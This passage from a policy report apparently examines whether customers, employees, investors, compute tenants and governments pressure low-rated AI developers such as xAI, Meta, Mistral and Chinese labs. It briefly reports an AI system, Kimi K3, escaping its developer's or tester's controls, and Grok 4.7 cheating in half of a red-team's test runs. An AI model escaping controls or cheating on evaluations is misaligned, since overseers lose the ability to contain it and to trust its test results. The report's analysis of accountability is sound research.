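| Kimi K3 and DeepSeek | Hosts and paying users, but not people who run the weights themselves | No sign of a collapse, and no good before-and-after figures | A few weeks | Chinese government |

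Customers had a clear influence in only one episode, in which they acted alongside OpenAI's staff. OpenAI was a high-rated developer, as the segmentation claim predicts. But it also had by far the most consumers, and the event contrasted it directly with a rival that had just suffered for refusing. Either fact could explain the reaction even if different developers' customers care equally about safety.

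The triggers also differ too much for the low-rated developers' episodes to serve as a control group. The ChatGPT boycott was about surveillance, weapons and opposition to the Trump administration. The Grok scandal was about sexual abuse of identifiable people. A user could feel strongly about both and have no opinion on whether a developer tests if its models can help someone make biological weapons.

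Only the break-ins and Kimi K3's escape came close to being failures of catastrophic-risk safety, since in each case an AI system got past its developer's or tester's controls. These cases drew the weakest visible response from consumers. Users of high-rated and low-rated developers responded alike, which suggests that consumers in general rarely act on such failures and that low-rated developers can avoid the consequences without having unusually indifferent customers.

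## Who works for and finances the low-rated developers

Customers have rarely punished any developer for failing to guard against catastrophic risks, so pressure on low-rated developers depends heavily on their staff and funders. Both groups can also find out what a developer does more easily than customers can. A researcher who works there can see whether anyone tested a model before release, and a large investor can ask the company about it.

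### Movement between developers

The best-known figures on movement between AI developers come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. It reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

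This pattern would appear if employees who cared more about safety favored Anthropic, but Anthropic's commercial success would also produce it. The company was growing fast, its shares were gaining value, and engineers liked its coding models. The figures also include only one low-rated developer, Meta, which kept almost as many of its recruits as OpenAI did.

When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2023, 70% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. But the published results don't compare named employers, and no survey seems to have put the same questions to staff at high-rated and low-rated developers.

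### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) offers a rough comparison. It warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than people can understand or control them, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) is a copy of the public list from 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures.

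| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate |
| Mistral | 1 (anonymous) | no estimate |
| xAI | 0 | 0% |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek | 0 | 0% |

The first three percentages come from Andrew Trask's count, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask divided slightly later signatory totals by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. His percentage for Google is probably too high, because the 10,219 employees he used can't be all of Google, but the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other divisions.

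Later reports disagree about whether any xAI employees signed. El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo* gives 73 signatures from Meta employees and none from xAI. By 30 July the total had reached 1,273, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists xAI among the signatories' employers but gives no number for it. Either a few xAI employees signed late or Le360 made a mistake.

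In either case, very few signed the letter. At Google's rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have about 19 signatories, so xAI's absence is unlikely to be chance. The letter therefore offers some support for the segmentation claim in xAI's case.

Meta fits the claim much worse. Sixty-two of its employees signed, including Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI laboratory; Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research; and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk. If Meta had 3,000 people working on AI, 62 would be about 2% of them, close to Google's rate, although some of the signatories work outside AI.

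These people signed even though Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was emphasising a different risk. On the day the letter appeared, he argued that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would protect the world from control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The two positions are compatible, but the signatures show that a low-rated developer employs senior people who worry about losing control of AI and could object internally to a hasty release.

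### Why people may not sign

More than 90% of Anthropic's staff did not sign either, and they are surely not all indifferent to safety. Anthropic's employees also had an easier decision than most, because their chief executive had signed and the company endorsed the letter. OpenAI endorsed it too, but Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google offered only a general statement about developing AI safely. Some of the difference in signing between the three companies may therefore reflect what each employer wanted.

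An earlier letter produced a very different ranking. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees declared their solidarity with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Engadget counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. Five months later, about half as many Google employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", while the number from OpenAI rose from a little over 50 to at least 330. Employees' concern can't have changed that much in that time, so the number of signatures must also depend on the subject and on who asks people to sign.

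Fear probably matters too. About half of the February letter's signers withheld their names while their employers were negotiating with the Pentagon. Only 24% did so in July, when two large employers supported the letter.

An xAI employee had particular reasons to hesitate before signing the letter. One of its backers was Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley. Guidelight had already helped write an earlier letter warning investors about xAI's safety record, so signing meant joining a campaign backed by one of the company's public critics. Anonymity offers limited protection in a small company, and the organisers still had to verify where each person worked.

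Employees may also have signed contracts that restrict what they can say. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Both companies are high-rated, so having such agreements doesn't show that a developer is careless, but it makes employees' silence harder to interpret.

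The letter is least informative about Chinese laboratories. It is in English, and its signatories ask the American government to lead an effort that would affect China's most strategic industry. A researcher at Z.ai or DeepSeek could favour such an effort and still think it reckless to petition a foreign government publicly. The organisers probably also knew few people at these laboratories. A fair comparison would require a Chinese letter, addressed to Chinese institutions, that employees could sign at little personal risk.

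Finally, some people who care about safety will have disagreed with the letter. A Mistral engineer who thinks a few companies are the greatest danger may see a mechanism for pacing frontier development as a way to protect those companies' lead.

### Departures from xAI

xAI has lost all eleven of the people who founded it with Elon Musk. Half the founding team had gone by early February 2026, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in mid-March that nine of the eleven had left, and The Next Web (2026) reported on 28 March that the last had followed.

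Some former xAI employees blamed the company's attitude to safety for the departures. In interviews relayed by The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one said many colleagues were disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk said he had parted with some people in a restructuring meant to make the company faster.

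Others gave reasons unrelated to safety. Greg Yang, a co-founder, left because of Lyme disease. Vahid Kazemi, who worked on audio models, said in Observer that he found it boring that every laboratory was building the same thing, and that he had regularly worked 12-hour days, including weekends. The Decoder also mentions frustration that Grok had failed to catch up with its rivals. A company that is behind its rivals, reorganising and overworking its staff would lose people even with an excellent safety record.

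The case of Jimmy Ba shows why a list of departures is poor evidence of sorting. Ba was an xAI co-founder who led research and safety, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Four months after he resigned in February, a lawsuit described him as the main obstacle to caution at the company, though his role could have made his resignation look like the loss of its leading advocate of caution.

Devin Kim filed the lawsuit. He is an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and led the team that built research tools for improving Grok after its initial training. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* describes his allegations.

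- Kim repeatedly warned managers that releasing Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful behaviour and could help to spread weapons of mass destruction.
- Ba, his supervisor, told him that "AI will kill us all anyway" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly.
- Ba tried to avoid a legally required audit in the European Union by misrepresenting figures about Grok Code 1, a programming model.
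- In September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his findings on safety, Ba dismissed him.

These are one side's claims in a case that no court has decided. xAI and SpaceX had not responded publicly when Mullick (2026) reported the case in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*.

If Kim is right, people who care about safety do join low-rated developers, and some are dismissed. Colleagues who saw this would have good reason not to sign open letters. But the complaint also says that Musk had ordered proper testing and eventually had to intervene over a model. If so, the owner was more cautious than the manager who ran the work, and a complaint that reached him might have had some effect.

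Kim's case also shows that a farewell message can reveal little about why someone left. In October 2025 he announced on X that September had been his last month and praised the systems his team had built. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* reproduces part of the post. He sued xAI eight months later, so anyone counting safety-related departures in 2025 could easily have missed him.

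He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, was still advising xAI in February, so the company had kept at least one link to specialists in catastrophic risk.

Careful people also leave high-rated developers. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that, in the same month as the xAI resignations, researchers who worked on safeguards quit OpenAI and Anthropic and warned about the risks. Sorting would require careful people to leave low-rated developers at a higher rate than high-rated ones, and nobody has published figures on departures by reason for both kinds of company.

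### The price of hiring

If a poor safety record puts off researchers, a low-rated developer should have to pay more for equally good ones. Meta has offered top researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to The Next Web. However, Meta was also trying to catch up with rivals that wanted the same few people, and either this or its safety record could explain the size of the offers.

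The useful comparison would be between offers to the same person. Suppose a researcher turns down $3 million a year from a low-rated developer and accepts $2 million from a high-rated one. She values the other differences between the jobs, including the quality of her colleagues and the prospects of the shares, at $1 million a year or more. Surveying such candidates could show how much of that difference they attribute to safety. Without such a survey, there is no good evidence that weak safety practices have made hiring more expensive for any of the six developers, though there is also little reason to think the added cost is zero.

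A developer can also avoid the problem by needing fewer people. In November 2026, xAI's parent laid off about 60 of the staff behind Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The tool had been controversial, but the available reports describe the layoffs as part of a shift of resources and not as a response to the controversy.

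### xAI's investors

xAI announced a $20 billion funding round in early January 2026, while the controversy over Grok's sexualised images was growing, as Mullick's newspaper reported at the time. This is only weak evidence that investors were indifferent to the scandal, because they negotiate rounds of that size over months, and many had probably committed their money before the worst publicity.

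Investors had more time to consider xAI's safety record before SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, sold shares to the public in June. *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI's Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX's IPO* describes a letter in which Guidelight and other nonprofits argued that this record could change how investors viewed the combined company. Kim filed his lawsuit days before the share sale.

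Neither seems to have had much effect. SpaceX had been expected to raise at most $75 billion, but investors reportedly wanted more than $250 billion of shares. Most of them were presumably attracted by rockets and satellite internet, and those who disliked xAI could not buy these businesses without it.

Even so, their money is going largely into AI. SpaceX put $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital spending, or 84%, into AI in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News.

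A public listing lets critics who buy shares propose resolutions, question executives, and sue if the company misled them about a serious risk. But Musk held a large majority of SpaceX's votes before the sale, through shares with extra voting rights, so outside shareholders are unlikely to outvote him, though they could embarrass him.

### Who funds the other five

The remaining low-rated developers depend on very different people for money.

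| Developer | Main sources of money | Who has the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's online shopping and cloud businesses | A group of Alibaba executives that can nominate most of the board |
| Z.ai | Chinese technology companies, state-backed funds and Hong Kong shareholders | Its founders, large investors and Chinese authorities |
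| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder also started | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng |
| Mistral | ASML, venture capital firms, Nvidia and a French state bank | Its founders and largest investors |

Meta is the clearest case of a company that investors can't easily discipline. Its advertising profits pay for its AI research, so it rarely has to raise capital. In 2024, a shareholder proposal asking Meta to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI won less than a fifth of the vote. Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes and opposed the proposal, so even a fifth of the total would have been about half of the remaining votes. A low vote at Meta therefore doesn't show that its other shareholders are indifferent. This proposal also didn't concern catastrophic risk.

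Mistral has more reason to listen to its investors. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral's September 2025 funding round for about 11% of the company. ASML also uses Mistral's models in its own products, so it could press for safety as both an owner and a customer, though it would probably care most about reliability and the security of its designs. Bpifrance, the French state bank, could ask for more on the public's behalf, but the French government also wants a national competitor to the American labs.

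Z.ai raised about $560 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Ordinary shareholders there can sell if they lose confidence, but they may worry most about American trade restrictions, which have applied to Z.ai since January 2025. The US government also restricts American investment in Chinese AI, so the law keeps out some Western investors who might have asked about safety, regardless of Z.ai's practices.

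State-backed investors in China could be the most demanding about safety if the government told them to be, or the most permissive if it wanted faster progress. In either case, their behaviour would reflect government policy more than how much investors in general value safety.

DeepSeek long avoided outside investors, but it has been seeking them. An investor could insist on safety tests before each release, and it would have the most bargaining power before signing. After that, an investor with a small stake and no veto can do little more than object.

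No investor in the six developers is publicly known to have made funding conditional on safety practices for catastrophic risks. Investors usually keep such terms private, so some may have set these conditions. A private condition can change what a company does, but it can't reassure the public or put pressure on rivals.

### SpaceX's rent from Anthropic and Google

xAI's most surprising source of money is the two high-rated developers that rent computers from its parent. Before SpaceX's shares went on sale, Anthropic agreed to lease the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains why this suited both sides. Anthropic had been limiting how much its paying users could do with Claude because it lacked computing power. Colossus 1 combined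 several types of chip, which made it awkward for training Grok, and xAI had reportedly used less than half of its capacity in 2025.

Google became a tenant too, and the sums are now enormous. Reports of them differ, and some describe future payments as current ones.

| Tenant | Monthly payment | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $3.1 billion | Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026 |
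| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029, if SpaceX delivers the capacity |

The figure for Google comes from SpaceX's regulatory filing, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. The New York Times reported about $800 million, but the filing is the better source for what the contract requires. The figure for Anthropic is also a reported commitment and not yet a regular payment. In the third quarter, Anthropic can't have been paying the roughly $3.1 billion a month that TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* reports, because three such payments would total $9.3 billion and SpaceX's entire AI division had revenue of only $7.56 billion.

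The claim that leases bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue can be checked the same way. Leases can't have earned more than the division's $7.56 billion in that quarter, which also includes sales of Grok. They could have been more than half of SpaceX's revenue only if the company's total was below about $15.1 billion. That is plausible, and the share should rise as the lease payments increase. At the full rates, the two tenants would pay about $12.1 billion a quarter.

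#### Financing a rival

The developers with the best safety grades are arguably financing one that received an F. SpaceX's AI division went from an operating loss of $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to a profit of $431 million a year later, and leases account for a large part of the change. Full rent would equal almost three quarters of what SpaceX spent on AI equipment and buildings in that quarter. Musk has been preparing Colossus 2, a larger data centre with a single type of chip, to train new versions of Grok.

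The effect depends on who else would have rented the computers. If another company would have paid $2.9 billion a month for Anthropic's share, Anthropic's decision gave SpaceX only an extra $200 million a month. Chips were scarce enough in 2026 that this was a serious possibility.

The leases may also divert SpaceX from building more capable models. In August, Musk renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and he has told staff that revenue per chip matters more than benchmark scores. He wants to divide computing power evenly between SpaceX's own products and its tenants, although demand for Grok Bot may change that. xAI can't train Grok on the chips that Anthropic rents. If renting out chips stays more profitable than Grok, xAI could become less of a risk because more of the frontier development would shift to its tenants.

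#### Holding leverage over it

On the other reading, Anthropic and Google have gained more power over xAI than any boycott could produce, because either can end its lease with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left and the computers it rents stood idle for three months before a new tenant took them at a 10% discount, SpaceX would lose about $12 billion in the first year. If a new tenant took them immediately at the same discount, it would lose about $3.7 billion. Even a 1% chance of losing Anthropic over safety would then mean an expected loss of $37 million to $120 million a year, which could justify a good deal of testing.

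xAI no longer meets the condition that a low-rated developer deals only with people who don't value safety, because its parent's largest computing customer is the company that has done most to promote a race to the top.

But neither Anthropic nor Google is publicly known to have used this power, for example by asking xAI to publish test results or answer the Future of Life Institute's survey as a condition of its lease. Anthropic needs the computers urgently, so a threat to give them up would be hard to believe. Musk says Anthropic wants another 10 gigawatts, more than thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1. xAI would also have reason to suspect that a competitor's safety demands were meant to slow it down.

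Anthropic also depends on SpaceX. If SpaceX withdrew the computing capacity, many of Claude's customers would face the old usage limits again, so Anthropic may become more reluctant to criticise xAI in public. So far the evidence favours the view that the deal finances xAI, because Anthropic is already paying and no safety condition has appeared. Anthropic's best opportunity to add one would be in the contract for the extra 10 gigawatts, before it depends on that capacity.

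## What led low-rated developers to change their safety practices

No investor or tenant is publicly known to have demanded better safety practices from a low-rated developer, but several of these developers have changed their practices anyway. Meta and xAI published safety frameworks, Meta delayed a product, and Chinese developers made their newest models less useful to hackers. The events just before each change and the developer's stated reason for it are some evidence of its cause, but not proof, because an earlier event may have had no influence and companies prefer reasons that flatter them.

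### Safety frameworks and government deadlines

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. The table shows the graded developers' frameworks alongside what governments were doing at the time.

| Date | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | |
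| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes one | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes one on 17 May | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments on 21 May |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes one on 3 February; xAI publishes a draft | The Paris summit, the deadline agreed in Seoul, opens on 10 February |
| July 2025 | | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes a final version on 20 August | EU duties for general-purpose models begin on 2 August |
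| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53, in force from January 2026 |
| April 2026 | Meta publishes a fuller framework | |
| January 2027 | | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |

The signatories of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, but only eight and a half months after making the promise and a week before the deadline. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) gives the Seoul commitment as the reason.

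Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published frameworks in the same month as Meta, and xAI published its draft. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post written when Meta's document appeared, predicted "several more of these in the next week" as companies tried to look as if they were meeting the deadline. These companies have very different customers, who are unlikely to have all become concerned about safety in the same few weeks, so the shared deadline is a much better explanation.

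The race to the top still had some influence. In Seoul, governments asked companies to adopt a kind of document that Anthropic had invented and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already imitated. The commitments also carried no penalty, so a company that missed the deadline mainly risked embarrassment. Meta may therefore have acted to protect its reputation with governments and journalists rather than with WhatsApp users.

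Embarrassment did not lead every low-rated developer to publish a safety framework. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Mistral also signed the commitments in Seoul, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both among the signatories that had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. None of these companies had a public framework in June 2026, so only the two American companies among the four low-rated signatories had kept their promise to publish one.

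Law probably had more influence on xAI's final version, which appeared 18 days after the EU's duties began. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which commits developers to writing a framework. Meta refused to sign, but the underlying law still applies to it.

The wording of the documents also suggests legal influence. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Future of Life Institute found nearly the same figures in a separate compliance document that Anthropic updated in March 2026, while Anthropic's older policy uses the term only for far more extreme events. Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its 2026 version adds loss of control, which the EU code requires signatories to assess. By then, Meta had also hired many new researchers,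 who may have wanted the addition themselves.

These laws don't reach every low-rated developer. California's applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of that. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, so its rules cover Mistral's largest models, and also the largest Chinese models if their developers offer them in Europe. A signatory of the EU code can send its full framework to regulators without publishing all of it, so Mistral may have one that outsiders haven't seen.

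### Changes in the FLI index

Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's overall score dropped by at least 0.35, from a D (at least 1.0 but below 1.3 in this index) to 0.65.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score implied by the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
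| Meta | D | D+ | +0.02 to +0.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | −0.12 to −0.42 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | −0.13 to +0.17 |
| xAI | D | F | −0.35 to −0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | −0.53 to −0.83 |

The index did not grade Mistral in Winter 2025. Meta's two-place rise was due as much to changes among the companies ranked near it as to its own improvement, since it would have reached fourth even if its grade had stayed at D.

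Some of the change in grades could come from how FLI produced them. It kept 35 indicators from the earlier edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both are in Current Harms, which has nine indicators and makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted the nine equally, the additions could lower the overall score by at most 0.16, and by much less for a company that was already doing badly. One of the seven reviewers was also new. Four of the eight companies graded in both editions fell and only one rose, so the panel may have become stricter.

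xAI's fall is too large for the new indicators to explain alone. It also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, which left reviewers with less evidence. But they had specific complaints about its conduct, including the sexualised images and what one called "gaping holes" in its testing for dangerous abilities. xAI was therefore getting worse, in the reviewers' judgement, during a period when it raised $20 billion and its parent sold shares to the public.

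Meta's grade rose because of a more detailed framework, more testing, and rewards for people who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. Legal requirements may have prompted at least the more detailed framework, so the higher grade is weak evidence that the index put pressure on Meta.

Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, thinks the index has such an effect. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies now answer it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and only Meta and Z.ai replied among the low-rated developers. Still, answering 35 questions takes some effort, and a company that didn't care about its reputation would have little reason to do so.

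### Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok 4.7

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg disclosed that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes Muse as a personal AI agent. The delay was a much bigger step than publishing a policy document, so the reasons for it are especially useful for understanding why developers change their safety practices.

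Mark Zuckerberg described two pressures on AI developers to make their models safe, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said people will reject agents that don't act as they intend, so a developer that neglects this will fall behind. He also said companies face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm. He agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that market pressure would hold companies to account.

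The first reason, given by the head of a low-rated, consumer-focused developer, contradicts the segmentation claim because it implies that ordinary users do punish carelessness. But he was describing safety for the user. An agent that does exactly what its user wants will also help a user who wants to break into a hospital's computers. Concern about liability comes closer to protecting other people, because a victim can sue even if she has never used the product.

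Zuckerberg also had a reason to present the delay this way. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Zuckerberg was arguing that each company could decide its own pace. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was for safety and how much was because the product wasn't ready. The two reasons overlap, since an agent that leaks passwords is both unsafe and unfinished.

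xAI made a change of its own a week later, when it released Grok 4.7 with new safeguards. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, relays the company's claim that the model set records on two tests of whether it blocks malicious requests, one about biology and the other about hacking. If the claim is accurate, xAI improved the kind of safety that its paying customers have least reason to want.

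The company gave no reason for the new safeguards, and there are too many possible reasons to tell which mattered. EU regulators had gained new powers in August, Devin Kim's lawsuit had accused xAI of releasing Grok without proper safeguards, and SpaceX had new shareholders and was selling Grok to businesses. The model still cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs, so the improvement was at best uneven.

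### China's proposed export controls

Chinese developers made the clearest recent change. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's recent models also had weaker offensive abilities, and it did not release the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. Of the three, only Alibaba has a grade in the FLI index.

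On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of controlled exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI.

- **Bans.** Companies could not export AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.
- **Licences.** Companies would need permission to export the core technology of a leading model, including its weights. ChinaTalk explains that a model would qualify if it took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures.

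No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October, and only four had reached the second, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen. The third threshold is much vaguer. Its measures include how often people use a model and how well it performs on safety, so a Chinese developer could bring a model under the controls by making it unusually safe.

The draft has large exceptions. A company could still sell foreigners access to a controlled model through an app or website without a licence. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and some open-source exports would get automatic approval. This gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the public could comment until 15 November. However, one part took effect immediately,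 and companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October.

#### Weighing the possible motives

The timing and content of the changes suggest that the government prompted them. Tencent released Hy4 about three weeks after the proposal, and developers weakened the abilities that the proposal would ban. There are no similar reports of them removing knowledge of biology, which the proposal does not mention. China's economic planning agency had also said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards.

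Some precautions came before the October draft. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August. The draft can't have caused this, although officials may have made their wishes known privately by then. If developers removed hacking material from the data used in the first stage of training, they probably also began before October, since that stage takes months.

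At least one senior scientist seems personally worried. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, told an audience in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level where "it's actually possible to do harm". By including biology, he went further than the government's proposal, which concerns cyberattacks. His remark shows that a Chinese developer can employ senior people who take catastrophic risks seriously, though he made it when such views had official approval.

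Commercial motives are hardest to separate from state pressure in Alibaba's case. A customer who can't download Qwen has to buy access from Alibaba or a company it has authorised. Keeping the weights private also avoids the need for an export licence, which the draft proposal would require. But Alibaba had already withheld the weights of top models, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, so it saw the commercial advantage before the proposal.

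If Alibaba continues this way, it will become more exposed to reputational pressure, so a government rule could make customers' opinions matter more to an open-weight developer.

The government's motives are also mixed. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks cyber activity in the region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees advanced cyber abilities as strategic assets. A government with that view might want to keep such abilities at home rather than eliminate them. Comparing the models these companies sell inside and outside China would help settle the question. If only the foreign versions are weaker, export policy is the likely reason.

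#### Accountability to the state

These events support the view that Chinese developers are accountable to a different authority rather than unaccountable. Although their customers may care little about safety frameworks, several of these developers changed their models within weeks of a government proposal. Meta, by comparison, took more than eight months to keep a promise it had signed.

Until October, though, Chinese authorities had required little on catastrophic risk. *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* (Singh, 2025) describes 2023 rules that require generative AI providers to protect personal data and respect intellectual property, and later rules on labelling AI-generated content. Lawmakers were also preparing to add sections on AI to the cybersecurity law. A company could meet these obligations without testing whether its model helps to make a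 weapon.

China's guidance on severe risks is mostly voluntary. A national risk-management standard covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to develop weapons, but companies don't have to follow it. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also signed safety commitments drawn up by a state research institute, which include assessing how people could abuse frontier systems and taking precautions when publishing open models. One of FLI's reviewers dismissed the commitments as "generic".

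The reviewers also objected more broadly that deferring entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. They have a point, because a developer learns what its model can do months before any official does, and some dangers may arise while only its own staff are using the model. A company that waits for instructions will also do nothing about a risk its regulator has overlooked.

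A developer that waits for rules instead of acting on its own is less at fault when its regulator is active. A firm rule that a company obeys may protect the public better than an ambitious promise it can later withdraw. Outsiders can't see which private instructions Chinese developers receive, or whether those developers would take more care than the state asks. Z.ai's reviews in August suggest that at least one of them sometimes does.

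### Routes that do not depend on customers

Governments, distributors and courts elsewhere can also act against a developer whose customers are indifferent.

| Route | Whom it can reach | Copies of the weights that people already have |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulators | Any developer that offers a model in the EU | They can order a withdrawal, but private copies remain |
| App stores | Developers with phone apps, such as xAI, Meta and DeepSeek | No effect |
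| Cloud hosts | Open-weight developers whose users rent computers | No effect on people with their own hardware |
| Government purchasing rules | Developers that sell to the state, and suppliers that use their models | Officials can be told not to use them |
| Lawsuits | Developers with assets that a court can seize | Damages afterwards, but no recall |

The EU route is the broadest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta, which took in about $200 billion in 2025, could be fined up to $6 billion. For DeepSeek, with revenue of roughly $120 million a year, the maximum would be €15 million, more than a tenth of its revenue. Collecting a fine from a company with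 no European office would be harder.

App stores can act faster. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian stores in January 2025 while the country's privacy regulator was questioning the company, and South Korea suspended new downloads weeks later. Both cases concerned personal data, and neither affected people running DeepSeek's weights. Removing an app also doesn't take down the website. Cloud hosts have similar power over customers who rent models from them, but little reason to use it while the models sell well.

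Governments can penalise or support a developer through what they buy. Several, including Australia's, have banned DeepSeek from official devices over data security concerns, but the American government has become an important customer of xAI. The Future of Life Institute records a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and a plan to offer Grok-based tools to about 3 million military and civilian staff. Another agreement gives any federal agency 18 months of access for 42 cents. That price brings in almost no revenue, so xAI presumably values the official endorsement and the later contracts it may bring.

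European governments have similar leverage over Mistral, which earns 10% to 15% of its revenue from defence and has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. France could make a published safety framework a condition of its next contract. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that choices about how customers use its models "are not our business", but he could less easily disclaim responsibility for the company's own conduct, which a framework would cover.

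Lawsuits let people who never bought a product impose a cost on its developer. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they link to chatbots, and a jury found against Meta for $375 million over child safety, which is less than Meta's daily revenue.

Liability would give a developer far too little reason to prevent a catastrophe if the damage could exceed everything it owns. A company worth $5 billion that caused $100 billion of harm could pay at most a twentieth of the cost. People harmed by an open-weight model would also have to show that its developer was responsible for what a stranger did with an altered copy.

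None of these routes can put safeguards back into weights that people have already downloaded, so someone must act before release. China's proposed licences would apply before release to the country's largest models, and the EU's rules can too if a developer wants to offer its model there legally. Customers, courts and app stores mostly respond after release.

### How one careless developer can weaken its rivals' promises

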